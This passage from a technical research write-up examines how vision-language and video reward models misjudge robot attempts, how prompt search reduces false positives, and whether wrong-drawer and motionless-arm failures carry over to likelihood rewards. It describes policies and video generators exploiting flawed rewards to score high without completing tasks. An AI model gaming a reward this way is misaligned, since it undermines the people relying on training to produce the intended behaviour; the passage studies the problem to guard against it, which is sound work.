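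Lee and colleagues give similar examples from real robots. One is the toy monkey held above the towel. In the other two, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored attempts to open a drawer. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to the side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe both videos, it described a firm grip and a successful pull in the failed attempt, while its description of the successful one stopped with the gripper in front of the handle. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. These are three selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

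False positives do more damage than missed successes. If the model misses a success, the robot loses some useful feedback but may be rewarded for the next one. A false positive rewards the robot for something other than the task, and the robot can collect more reward by repeating it.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false positives by rewriting the instruction, without retraining the model:

1. They collected three demonstrations and marked the moments at which the task was complete.
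2. They cut each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments, so most clips show an unfinished task.
3. A second vision-language model looked at examples that the first had misjudged and proposed a new instruction.
4. If the new instruction scored better on the clips, they kept it and repeated the process, for 100 rounds in all.

The score for an instruction was

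share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

For placing a can, the model accepted every finished clip with the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. The new instruction scores 1.007 and the original 0.749. An instruction that makes the model answer "no" to everything scores 1.000, and once the search found such an instruction, it rarely found a better one. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

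The new instructions describe visible details, such as the colour of a nut or whether a mug is fully under the coffee machine. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the model interpreted the image that way. In simulation, the new instructions raised policy success by up to 40 points over the original ones. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success was about 20 points higher after 100 attempts, and similar to that achieved by training with a hand-defined test of success.

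This remedy addresses premature success but may not address errors about which object was used. All the clips come from demonstrations, so every failure among them is an unfinished attempt at the right task. A model could classify every clip correctly and still accept the wrong drawer. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction tuned to so few videos might not work if the lighting or camera changes.

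### What should carry over to video models

All these robot experiments trained policies on vision-language reward models. None of them used a likelihood reward or compared the robot with a goal video, so they are only indirect evidence about those methods.

Some related experiments train a video generator instead of a robot. *CoRe* (2026) trained a generator against a frozen reward model that had been trained on human preferences. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones, 0.753 to 0.554. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a generator had to draw a path through a maze, and a vision-language model judged the result. The generator learned to show smooth, confident movement along wrong paths. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) also describes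 generated robot videos that earned high scores without showing the task completed. The loss of motion in CoRe resembles the motionless arm that VIPER's reward favoured at the full frame rate, but the cause may be different, since CoRe's reward does not measure predictability.

The rule about competing outcomes should carry over in full, because its derivation uses only the total reward for each attempt and does not depend on how a program calculates it. If the total is the log-likelihood of the attempt's video, the formula becomes

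π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × p(video of τ)^(1/b)

where p is the video model. An outcome grows if the model finds its videos more probable than those of its competitors.

It is less clear whether a likelihood reward would reinforce opening the wrong drawer. If the model was trained only on videos of the middle drawer, opening the upper one should earn a lower reward because it is unfamiliar. But if the expert videos show both drawers and the model receives no instruction or task label, the two may be equally probable. With Robometer, opening the wrong drawer scored above average because attempts that achieved nothing scored low. A likelihood reward can instead be high for a still arm, because its next frame is easy to predict. In that case, training could make the policy keep the arm still more often and open either drawer less often.

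Likelihood rewards also tend to be optimised much more strongly. Robometer's scores lie between 0 and 1, while the log-likelihoods of two videos can differ by hundreds of nats. With b = 1, a difference of 10 nats favours one attempt over another by a factor of about 22,000. The highest-scoring attempts therefore matter more than the averages, and VIPER's exploration bonus also changes the outcome.

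For a goal video, the danger depends on what the program compares. The robot's arm and most of the cabinet look much the same whichever drawer it opens, so a program that compares whole pictures could easily score opening the wrong drawer above an attempt in which nothing moves. Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that similarity scores can cause this problem on some tasks. They tested LIV, a model that scores how well the final picture matches the instruction. In the restricted version of their experiments, training on LIV increased wrong-object failures in all four tests with a blue decoy, but in none of the four with a red decoy and none of the six with drawers.

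Rewards that track only the named object, as in Dream2Flow, should be safer. If the program tracks the middle drawer, pulling the upper one doesn't count as progress, which is similar to the effect of the repair that puts the other drawers back. The policy could still be rewarded for opening the wrong drawer if the tracker follows that drawer or the generated video shows it opening.

For nearly all the methods, accuracy at telling good videos from bad ones does not guarantee that a reward will train a good policy. The ranking tests for VIPER and Diffusion Reward mostly compared expert videos with random or clumsy ones. Robometer also did well on that kind of comparison, with an AUROC of 0.914, but was close to guessing when the failures looked competent. In WAM-RL, the similarity measure that best separated successes from failures did not train a better policy. A more useful test would compare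 successes with skilful attempts at the wrong task.

The check before training has to be adapted. VIPER's agents start with random movements, which almost never open a drawer, so there would be no wrong-object failures to score. An engineer could run the check on policies saved at different stages of training. For rewards that keep changing, such as PROGRESSOR's, the scores would have to come from the reward model at the same stage as the policy.

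Researchers could run a first test without training a robot, by training a video model on demonstrations of the middle drawer and using it to score the 512 attempts by Luo and colleagues' starting policy. If the wrong-drawer attempts scored above average or scored highest, researchers could then do a training run like the one by Luo and colleagues to find out whether the rule holds for likelihood rewards.
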